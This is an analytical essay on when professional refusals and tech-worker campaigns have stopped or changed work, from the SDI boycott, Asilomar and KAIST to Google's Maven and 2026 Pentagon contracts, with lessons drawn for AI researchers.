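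In 1986 the budget cuts forced managers to limit several technologies, and by one count SDI had restructured or reduced almost half of its projects. But a report by aides to three Democratic senators, based on interviews with more than 75 people involved in the research, blamed the changes on technical failures rather than a lack of money.

There is even less evidence that refusing to do the work slowed SDI. Of the $959 million in fiscal 1985 contracts that Congress's auditors could classify, American businesses received 83.4%, the Energy Department's laboratories 6.6% and universities 1.9%, or $18.6 million (GAO, *Strategic Defense Initiative Program*, 1986). The budget of the branch that recruited academics grew from $28 million to $111 million the next year, but that was still only 4% of SDI's defence budget. Even if every university in the country had refused, the companies could have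 continued with most of the work.

The programme did not run short of academics either. It had 66 university contracts in fiscal 1985, so the roughly 3,000 inquiries came to about 45 per contract. Researchers have sometimes stopped a kind of work, as biologists did before the 1975 Asilomar conference and those boycotting the South Korean university KAIST did in 2018, but SDI had plenty of people to replace those who refused. At Cornell itself, the electrical engineer J. R. Shealy used SDI money for pioneering research on semiconductor crystals. In Britain, the Pentagon placed another $10 million of SDI work in December 1986, after more than half of the scientists approached had signed the pledge.

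Military money could also reach researchers without their knowledge. In January 1988 the radical magazine Science for the People described how the Houston Area Research Center divided military projects into classified and unclassified parts and passed the unclassified parts to universities. After several rounds of subcontracting, many professors and students did not know that the Pentagon was paying. Someone who had signed the pledge could therefore have worked on SDI without knowing it.

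### The physicists' report and the end of the Cold War

The most authoritative criticism of SDI came from the American Physical Society, which published a 424-page study of directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) in April 1987. The study group concluded that scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack. Some technologies had to improve by a factor of 100 and others by a factor of a million or more, according to The Scientist's *APS* (1987). Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory disputed the study on ten technical points, and the study's chairmen answered each one in *Debate on APS directed energy weapons study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987).

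The boycott did not produce this report, because the society had authorised the study in November 1983, a year and a half before the pledge. A senior Pentagon official had encouraged the study, wanting an impartial assessment from "a prestigious professional organization" (Physics Today, 1987). Critics thought such assessments were turning Congress against the programme. In The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, a critic of SDI argued that many members of Congress had noticed the programme's declining technical credibility and were increasingly unwilling to grant its funding requests. But Congress granted 69% of the first request it decided after the report, slightly more than the 67% it had granted the year before. The report may have helped to sustain the deep cuts, but there is no sign that it increased them.

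The end of the Cold War had a clearer effect. Congress granted the smallest share of the president's SDI request in fiscal 1991, the first budget requested after the fall of the Berlin Wall. It cut SDI from $4.0 billion to $2.9 billion, then redirected the programme towards a smaller, limited defence. By 1993, when the defence secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era", the country had spent more than $30 billion on SDI, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993). The collapse of the Soviet Union had removed the main reason for a shield against thousands of missiles. But other kinds of missile defence survived, and from fiscal 1996 to 1998 Congress gave them more than the president had asked for.

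Historians have not found that the boycott stopped SDI. Wolfe (2015) writes in *Wolfe on Bridger, 'Scientists at War'*, a review of Bridger's later book, that the boycott "did not stop" the Defense Department. Bridger treats the boycott as a turning point in scientists' activism because it united older physicists who had advised governments with younger ones who had protested against the Vietnam War. The boycott was impressively organised, but it probably had only a small effect on the weapons.

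### Refusing work and withdrawing approval

The pledge's organisers seem to have understood that they had little leverage as workers. They mentioned legitimacy and political acceptance in their text, and did not predict that SDI would run out of physicists. They refused the work mainly to show their disapproval. In 1986, the Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz proposed that physicists everywhere gradually withdraw all work that fed the arms race. His audience largely shared his worries but responded with little more than friendly tolerance.

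Withholding approval probably mattered more than refusing contracts. Universities received $18.6 million from SDI in fiscal 1985, while a 1% cut in the programme's 1987 budget would have been $32 million. So if the signers made Congress sceptical enough to make even that small a cut, they cost SDI more than they could have by turning down all of its 1985 university contracts.

States need scientists' approval when the people who control the money cannot judge a technology themselves. Few members of Congress could tell whether a laser in space would destroy a missile, so SDI's managers wanted famous universities to take part, and they were annoyed when opponents gained similar attention. In 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from an SDI advisory panel, saying that nobody could write reliable software for the system. His objection then reached the front page of the New York Times,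 according to R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?* Many computer scientists could have made the same argument, but Parnas was an insider who gave up a well-paid position to make it.

Refusing money can make disapproval more convincing in the same way, because it means giving something up, which answering a survey hardly does. When the retired physicist William Shurcliff polled members of the National Academy of Sciences, 461 opposed SDI and only 20 supported it, but he had told them that the programme was "doomed to failure" and only 36% replied. The pledge to refuse SDI money was stronger evidence of what scientists believed, at least for signers who could otherwise have received it.

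However, a government often needs the approval of only a few well-known scientists. About 90 scientists joined a committee that supported SDI, including the physicist John Wheeler and a former president of the National Academy. Although 6,500 had signed the pledge, the committee was enough to make the question look open. The public was not following the scientists closely in any case. In January 1985, 62% of Americans thought a Star Wars system could work, and in November, after months of campaigning, 58% still did.

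A government can also replace its critics. Around 1970, scientists who had advised the White House testified against President Nixon's plan for an earlier missile defence, and Bridger argues that their technical case ultimately turned Congress against it. This slightly overstates their influence, since the Senate let the plan go ahead by a single vote in 1969 and the army built one site. But Nixon took the criticism seriously enough to abolish his science advisory committee in 1973. Later administrations drew more of their advisers from military and industrial research. Bridger describes the people whom government work then attracted as "loyal talent" (quoted in Hamblin, 2016, *Scientists who Collaborate with the Military*).

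Frontier labs' funding depends less on scientists' approval than SDI's did. Customers can see whether a model writes good code, and investors bought Anthropic's shares the day after prominent scientists called the company unsafe. But customers and legislators cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, so a lab that wants to convince them still needs researchers to vouch for the model's safety.

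## When has a whole profession's refusal stopped a kind of work?

In 1974 biologists around the world put off some of their own experiments for about seven months. Few other professions have halted work that their members were able and willing to do. Physicists signed a pledge against SDI, but plenty of others were willing to take the money. A refusal is more likely to work if nearly everyone with the necessary skill joins it, or if somebody can punish those who don't, usually by taking away a licence or a grant.

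### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so Berg held off. Three years later Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments until an international meeting could assess them. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments that used animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other work on recombinant DNA could continue.

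Many scientists protested, but the moratorium "was universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret violation could have gone unnoticed, though none has come to light since. Few laboratories had the technique, and the people who ran them mostly knew each other. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main method. Cohen also controlled a ring of bacterial DNA that other researchers needed to carry foreign genes into cells. He later recalled sending it only to people who agreed in writing not to use it for the most worrying experiments.

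Biologists lost only some months by waiting, and none fell behind a rival as long as the rivals waited too. They could also use the moratorium to prepare for what came next, as Stanford did when it filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the moratorium. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says that Nobel laureates argued on both sides. He says the participants began to set guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability and laboratory leaks. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for riskier work, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

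In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued similar rules for the research it funded. Scientists who broke them could then lose their funding. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several grants after using recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval. Journals did less to enforce the refusal. *Science* and *Nature* published the original appeal, but the refusal lasted only seven months, which was too short for much forbidden work to be submitted for publication.

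The moratorium ended because the rules replaced it, as its organisers had intended. Few biologists wanted a longer one, especially once legislators and activists joined the argument. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the history magazine Distillations. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

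### Doctors and executions

American medicine has far more formal power over its members than biology does, but it has not stopped doctors from helping with executions. The American Medical Association has opposed their participation since 1980, soon after states began adopting lethal injection. *From "Letheon" to Lethal Injection* (Jackson, 2006) quotes the physician Robert Truog, who argued that executing a prisoner lies "far outside the medical sphere".

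The refusal had its greatest effect in California. The state executed prisoners with one drug to make them unconscious, a second to paralyse them and a third to stop the heart. If the first drug failed, a paralysed prisoner might suffer terribly without anyone noticing. *When Law and Ethics Collide* (Gawande, 2006) recounts that in February 2006 a federal judge ordered the state to have an anaesthesiologist supervise the execution of Michael Morales or drastically change its method.

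California found two anaesthesiologists willing to attend Morales's execution. They withdrew when an appeals court added a requirement that they give more medication themselves if he woke or was in pain, according to Human Rights Watch. The state found nobody to replace them and declined to use a massive dose of the first drug alone, which a spokesperson said "would take too long". California has not executed anyone since.

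The doctors stopped the execution that night, but judges and a governor were mainly responsible for keeping executions from resuming. In December 2006 the same judge found that the state's procedure could lead to unconstitutional executions. A state appeals court later threw out a new procedure because officials had skipped the required public notice, according to Prison Legal News' *California's Lethal Injection Protocol Invalidated for Failure to Comply with APA*. Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium in March 2019, the Death Penalty Information Center reports.

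Other states found substitutes. Liptak (2006), in *Judges Set Hurdles for Lethal Injection*, reported that a judge had told North Carolina to find medical staff for an execution the following week. The state offered instead to use a brain-wave machine that estimates whether a person is conscious, and the judge let the execution go ahead. Missouri wrote to 298 anaesthesiologists and none agreed to help, but in 2007 an appeals court approved a procedure that didn't need one. In Kentucky, an emergency medical technician and a phlebotomist (a worker trained to draw blood) inserted the needles, and the Supreme Court upheld the state's procedure in 2008.

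Drug companies caused the states more trouble when they began refusing to supply execution drugs around 2011. Some states then bought other drugs from pharmacies whose names they kept secret, and Alabama executed a man with nitrogen gas in 2024. States executed more than 40 people in 2025.

Medicine also struggled to discipline its own members. The AMA can expel a doctor, but most doctors don't belong to it, and expulsion doesn't remove a licence. In 2006, only two states barred doctors from executions entirely (O'Reilly, 2006, *Controversial California ruling focuses on physician role in execution*). Many others protected the doctors who took part by hiding their names or giving them legal immunity. North Carolina's medical board threatened to punish participants, but the state's highest court ruled in 2009 that the board had no power to do so. The American Board of Anesthesiology made a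 more credible threat in 2010, when it said it would revoke the certification of members who took part in lethal injections. Many hospitals require that certification.

An ethical code also doesn't guarantee that members will refuse, and a state needs only a few who are willing. In a 2001 survey led by the physician Neil Farber, 41% of the doctors who replied said they would carry out at least one of the forbidden tasks, and only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject.

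### The KAIST boycott

AI researchers have organised one well-known refusal of their own. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a military AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The centre would reportedly develop weapons that could find and destroy targets without human control (Future of Life Institute, 2018). On 4 April more than 50 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, said they would not collaborate with any part of KAIST until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control" (Fortune, 2018).

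The president made that promise almost immediately. The 56 signers called off the boycott five days after the announcement, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018).

The organiser, Toby Walsh, called KAIST's quick response a success, but it was only a statement, which is level one on the five-level scale. KAIST said it had never intended to build autonomous weapons, so it may have given up nothing. NDTV reported that the centre still planned to work on command systems, navigation for large undersea vehicles, and software that recognises and tracks objects. An autonomous weapon would need such recognition and tracking software, and the boycotters could not check how the centre used it. They had also risked very little, since they could easily work with other universities.

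### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life, including proteins and DNA, could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things overwhelmingly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of the scientists had once hoped to make them, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute.

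*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group trying to design and build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who shared the grant, later joined those warning against the idea. John Glass, who had worked on synthetic cells for much of the previous 20 years, told Ornes that the arguments made him feel ill.

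The refusal has held so far. No research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. But nobody could create one yet. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it could become possible in 10 to 30 years. Scientists have therefore given up a distant ambition, which is much easier than giving up a method that already works.

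Funders have started to turn the warning into rules. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other American philanthropies say they won't pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main research funder merely added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

The US government went furthest. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. For most academic biologists, that penalty is about as serious as losing a licence. Universities that take federal money for life sciences must also report privately funded work of this kind. A company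 that needs no federal money could still go ahead, and according to the policy, stopping everyone would take a new law. No government had passed one by September, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

Controlling funding is an imprecise way to enforce a refusal. The same policy covers many other experiments on dangerous microbes, and it keeps 40 projects suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to the article that Huxiu republished.

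Scientists also disagree about where the forbidden work begins. The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins. Adamala would draw the line there, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, thinks mirror ribosomes could make useful medicines and are still far from a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins, wants the line set well short of the final step, because even a small breach of a line set later could be disastrous. The biochemist David Perrin doubts the danger itself, arguing that some existing antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria and that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals.

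| | Recombinant DNA | Executions | KAIST | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of field | Perhaps a few hundred people | Tens of thousands of anaesthesiologists, and many more other doctors | Thousands of AI researchers, of whom 56 signed | Small |
| Who could discipline defectors | Colleagues at first, then the NIH | Medical and certifying boards, though states protected participants | Nobody | Funders, for scientists who need grants |
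| Cost of refusing | A few months' delay | A fee | Contact with one university | A distant research goal |
| Substitutes | Almost none | Technicians, machines, other methods | KAIST's own staff and Hanwha | None yet |
| How long it held | Seven months, until rules replaced it | Never complete | Five days, until KAIST's promise | Two years so far |

### How AI research compares

Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so a researcher expelled from a professional society for working at a frontier lab could keep working there. Licensing alone would make little difference, as the doctors' experience shows. Their refusal mattered in California because a judge had ordered the state to use an anaesthesiologist in an execution or change its method. AI researchers would gain similar leverage if the law required independent experts to approve each large training run, since those experts could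 stop a run by refusing approval.

A research funder also couldn't do for AI what the NIH did for recombinant DNA, because frontier labs get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want the work to continue. The closest equivalents of Cohen's ring of DNA are advanced chips and trained models, and companies control both.

AI researchers would also give up much more than the biologists did. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. Several companies in more than one country compete for the same people, so if a researcher at one lab refuses to do the work, a colleague can take it on and rival labs gain an advantage.

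AI development is also well under way. Biologists postponed experiments that few people had tried, and nobody has made a mirror bacterium, whereas AI companies already earn billions from the models they would have to stop improving. Oehm considers the mirror-life debate easier than most because mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful. AI developers can't separate the useful from the dangerous as easily, because much of the training that makes a model more useful also makes it more capable of harm.

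AI researchers could still refuse something narrower than all frontier development, just as Berg's group put off only certain experiments. They could, for example, refuse training runs in which AI systems improve their successors without human supervision. They would have to agree on how much supervision is enough, which could be as contentious as the mirror ribosome. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written partly to draw lessons for AI, Grace (2015) asked how easy it had been for scientists to delay their research and how concrete the problem was before they became concerned. The biologists probably had an advantage on both counts, since they could name the experiments they feared and easily put them off.

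AI researchers have one advantage that American doctors lack. Frontier labs employ thousands of people, but probably no more than a few hundred could lead the training of a frontier model. Nobody has published a reliable count, but if that guess is right, they are about as numerous as the group that met at Asilomar. Many of them have worked together, and the bonuses suggest that companies consider them very hard to replace. If most of them refused at once, they could plausibly delay the next generation of models at every leading lab.

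Such a delay might not last long. The bonuses also show how much a lab would pay someone to defy the refusal, and labs could promote less experienced staff or give more of the work to AI models. All 298 anaesthesiologists turned Missouri down, but officials redesigned the procedure to do without them, and executions resumed. The biologists' refusal had to hold for only seven months before rules replaced it, and the NIH was ready to enforce those rules. AI researchers who won a few months' pause would likewise need a government willing to enforce rules.

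## When have technology workers changed their employers' contracts?

Employees who want their company to drop one customer only have to change their own managers' minds; they don't need their whole profession to join them. Technology workers have done this a few times since 1970, usually with much help from journalists. Their most famous win was at Google in 2018, but the company abandoned the resulting policy less than seven years later.

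### Polaroid and apartheid

In 1970 two employees at Polaroid's Massachusetts headquarters, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, noticed a sample identity card for South Africa's Department of Mines on a bulletin board. They soon learned that the South African government was using Polaroid's instant cameras to make passbooks, the documents that controlled where Black people could go (Dissent's *When Polaroid Workers Fought Apartheid*). By Polaroid's own figures, its equipment took 20% of all passbook photographs that year (The Harvard Crimson's *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid*).

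Hunter, Williams and a few colleagues formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. According to Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*, they demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa completely, announce this in the United States and South Africa, and give its South African profits to African liberation groups. That October they called for a boycott, the first of an American company over its dealings with South Africa.

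Polaroid first denied doing business in South Africa, then admitted it and sent a fact-finding mission. Under what it called an experiment, the company would stay in the country but stop selling to the government, and its local distributor would raise Black workers' pay. Williams had already resigned in protest, and Polaroid fired Hunter.

For six years, the campaign's main gain was Polaroid's ban on sales to the South African government, but the company's distributor was secretly breaking it. In 1977 a Boston Globe reporter found that the distributor was selling to the government through a Johannesburg pharmacy, in unmarked cartons. The reporter published a receipt for a sale to the agency that issued passbooks. Polaroid ended all its sales in South Africa that year.

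The workers can't take all the credit. Polaroid had held out against them for seven years, and by 1977 the Soweto uprising and the death in custody of the activist Steve Biko had turned many more Americans against apartheid. But the Globe's story was so damaging largely because the workers' campaign had led Polaroid to promise not to sell to the government. Without that promise, the receipt would have recorded an ordinary sale. *The World Is Watching* (2006), a history of the experiment, argues that it also led other American companies to question their presence in South Africa and inspired students to campaign for divestment.

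The group never had more than a handful of members inside Polaroid, and the company could easily replace them. Their influence came from what they knew and from the outsiders who took up their cause.

### Project Maven

Google's workers had far more leverage and won much faster. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the volume of drone video. Google's software would pick out objects, such as vehicles, for them to look at. Most of Google's staff learned of the work only when the technology site Gizmodo reported it in March 2018.

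Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. Google replied that the software was for non-offensive uses. Roughly 4,000 people signed the letter, nearly one in 20 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. At least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

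On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Greene had some reason to tell angry employees that they had been heard, but leaked emails also suggest that the protest mattered. According to the emails, the work was worth about $15 million over 18 months and could grow to $250 million a year. Google therefore probably had not lost interest in the contract, and the protest is the best explanation for its decision.

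A week later Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. They still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly, it said, because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security approvals the contract required, so it might have lost anyway. If the principles were the reason it withdrew, they led Google to give up a chance at a far larger contract than Maven.

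After Google's contract ended in March 2019, Palantir, a data-analysis company that works closely with the military, took over the work on Maven. Maven is now a core military system with funding for several years ahead.

Google's restraint did not last either. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance. A blog post co-written by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, justified the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". The workers who had won the pledge could not stop this, because the pledge was a company policy that managers could rewrite at any time.

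### Project Nimbus and the dismissals

Workers could not easily repeat the Maven victory against Project Nimbus, because that contract forbids Google and Amazon from giving in to a boycott or denying their services to particular Israeli government bodies. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that documents leaked in October 2025 showed the companies had also agreed to use a secret code to warn Israel if a foreign authority ordered them to hand over its data.

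On 16 April 2024 workers occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, by the organisers' count. It said they had disrupted the workplace, but some said they had only been bystanders. There were no reports of dismissals over the Maven petition. Google may have become less tolerant, though Maven's opponents had mostly signed letters and resigned, which an employer can tolerate much more easily than a sit-in.

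The contract's revenue was too small to explain why Google refused to cancel it. Even if Google had received the entire $1.2 billion in one year, it would have been about 0.3% of the company's 2024 revenue. Breaking the contract could have cost far more, because Israel could have sued and other governments might have stopped trusting Google with their data.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2024, Microsoft workers began a similar campaign called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is the company's cloud service). They held vigils and interrupted executives' speeches, and Microsoft fired several of them. In May 2025, the company said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

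That August the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic spying agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, it cut the unit off from some storage and AI services but continued the rest of its work for the Israeli military.

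The press seems to have mattered more than the protests. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. He thanked the newspaper for its reporting, since Microsoft's privacy commitments had kept the company from looking at what its customer was storing. More than a year of protests had not produced the same result. But the reporters had relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so some employees may have contributed more by talking to journalists than their colleagues did by demonstrating. The demonstrations also kept attention on the story during the review. Microsoft fired four more people after protests that August, including a sit-in at Smith's office.

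Polaroid and Microsoft gave way in similar circumstances. Both already had rules that critics could hold them to. Polaroid had promised not to sell to the South African government, and Microsoft's terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians. Reporters then proved that these rules were being broken. Microsoft could enforce its terms without accepting the protesters' wider demand to end all work for the Israeli military. Polaroid went further and left South Africa.

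### The April 2026 letter

On 27 April 2026, Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 600 had signed the request, though other outlets counted 560 or 580. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. They argued that Google could not see or stop what the Pentagon did with the company's AI on classified networks, so it could avoid contributing to harm only by staying off those networks.

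Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* says Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. The contract says the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

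The letter came late, but some employees had begun opposing the deal much earlier. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent it. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he lobbied the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Turner also drafted a set of limits for government contracts, which Google never evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that the company would not give in. Dean's sympathy did not stop the deal, so a few hundred more signatures on the letter probably would not have either.

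The number of signatures rose to about 1,000 by early May, or roughly one in 190 Alphabet employees, compared with nearly one in 20 for Maven in 2018, when Alphabet had less than half as many employees. Turner left the company. In June a Google director resigned over the military contracts (Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned in October (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

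Liguori then criticised Google in public, although employees had to sign a lifetime promise not to. Breese reported that in November an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the promise against people who criticised it after leaving. That is a change to one of the company's own rules, level three on the five-level scale, but it does not change the Pentagon contract. It could still help later campaigns, because former employees are among the few people who can tell the public what a lab is doing.

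Google still turns down some military work. In February it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. It isn't clear whether employees were involved in the review. If they were, the case would suggest that they have more influence over a specific weapon project, before Google has signed anything, than over a general contract.

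### Studies of many campaigns

In 2020 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, reviewed six years of activism by AI researchers and engineers, treating them both as a community of experts with shared beliefs and as workers bargaining with employers. He found some notable successes but considered the prospects for more uncertain. The review appeared two years after Maven and discussed a few prominent cases, so it is better evidence of how those workers succeeded than of the overall success rate.

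Pi and colleagues chose 43 disputes over AI from 87 candidates they found in a database of AI incidents, earlier academic studies and the news. One researcher coded each case, and another checked the coding against the evidence. They disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some sources, and settled these by discussion.

Professional groups, unions or employees took part in 14 of the 43 disputes, and in seven of those the organisation abandoned the AI system or project. But the 14 include disputes involving teachers in Houston, doctors at Stanford and Hollywood writers. Only two, Maven and Nimbus, were campaigns by technology workers against their own employer's contracts. The researchers coded Maven as abandoned, with a change of policy, and Nimbus as ongoing.

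The label "abandoned" also overstates Maven's success. It describes what Google did in 2018, but not Palantir taking over the work or Google deleting its pledge in 2025. Someone who wanted to keep AI out of drone warfare would score the case much lower than someone who wanted to keep Google out of it.

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, searched nearly 12,000 American newspaper articles for protests and other political acts by workers at Google and Microsoft, and found 153 up to March 2025. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22% of these actions, and lawsuits 16%. The most common cause was the workers' own pay and conditions, at 28%. War and Palestine together accounted for 14%, so most of the activism was unrelated to military customers, even at two companies known for political protest.

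Abdalla argues that workers win less often than they used to and that a more radical wing could make moderate campaigners more effective, but the study doesn't test either claim. For the study, a few current and recent employees, all of whom had taken part in protests, said which tactics they thought were risky or effective. They largely agreed, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

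### Why did workers lose leverage?

JS Tan, who helps run the archive Collective Action in Tech, and Clarissa Redwine, who wrote a book about the industry with Tan, say employers' treatment of technology workers changed in 2022. They told Blanc (2026), in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, that these workers used to be in such demand that employers spoiled them and often lived up to their progressive values. Then interest rates rose, and companies became less willing to spend lavishly on staff. Many employers also moved to the right, partly in reaction to their own employees' protests. They laid people off to save money, but they also targeted diversity staff, AI ethics teams and content moderators, which Tan sees as an attempt to regain power over the workforce. Redwine says organising reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, and that a new wave has since begun,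 mostly about AI.

People at Google describe something similar. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers, and that after Maven the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues didn't know about the April letter. If Granovetter was right that many people join only after seeing others do so, this lack of awareness would hurt a campaign badly.

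The dates fit less well. Abdalla's count of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Tan's archive recorded fewer actions in 2021 than in 2020, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022), although Tan and a colleague attributed this to a change in the kind of action workers were taking. Newspapers may also have lost interest in the subject. But employers were getting tougher before interest rates rose. Google fired four activists in November 2019, and the Nimbus contract dates from 2021.

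A bigger problem with explaining Google's 2026 decision by a weak job market is that companies have competed more fiercely for AI researchers since 2022, as the bonuses reported at Meta suggest. If having scarce skills were enough to give workers influence, senior DeepMind researchers should have had more of it in 2026 than ordinary engineers had in 2018.

Google had more to lose by agreeing to its employees' demands in 2026 than in 2018. In 2018 it gave up a small contract and some future business. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on limits, and OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the terms that Google's staff opposed. The US defence budget for 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems. Refusing the terms would have risked retaliation and given rivals the work. Tan and Redwine's account probably explains why fewer employees signed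 than in 2018, but the consequences of refusing better explain why Google ignored those who did.

Tan also argues that technology workers were never as powerful as they seemed. Most of them build future products, so a company can keep earning money for some time without them. New York Times technology staff struck on the day of the 2024 presidential election, with strong support, and nothing major broke. This seriously weakens workers who want to threaten short-term profits. It matters less for workers at a frontier lab who want to delay the next model, because building that model is the work they would withhold.

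### What the winners had in common

| Campaign | Money at stake | Could the company easily stop? | Outside publicity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaroid, 1970–77 | Small, according to the company | Yes | A newspaper proved secret government sales | Left South Africa |
| Maven, 2018 | About $15 million at first | Yes, by letting the contract expire | Leaked documents and months of coverage | Contract not renewed |
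| Nimbus, since 2021 | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | No | Years of coverage | Contract continues |
| Microsoft, 2024–25 | Part of one customer's business | Yes, by enforcing its own terms | A newspaper investigation | Some services cut |
| Google, 2026 | Undisclosed | Only at the risk of retaliation | Little before the deal | Contract signed |

The workers who succeeded all objected to a particular customer or contract, and the company could identify exactly what it was giving up. Google's staff objected to a single contract in the case of Maven, but in 2026 they opposed all classified work. They had a good reason, since nobody at Google can check what happens on a classified network, but they were asking the company to give up an entire market.

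Little money was at stake in any of the workers' wins, but that wasn't enough for them to win on Nimbus, which was also a tiny part of Google's business. The companies that gave way could also stop without breaking a contract or angering a government that could hurt them badly. Managers now know this and can ask for long contracts with no way out, like those Google and Amazon accepted for Nimbus. Workers therefore have their best chance before the company signs, when they are also least likely to know about the deal.

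Scarce skills are the weakest of the usual explanations for workers' success. They probably helped at Google in 2018, when the company was trying to hire AI researchers and feared losing them. But Polaroid and Microsoft fired protesters and later met part of their demands, and the Google employees with the scarcest skills failed in 2026.

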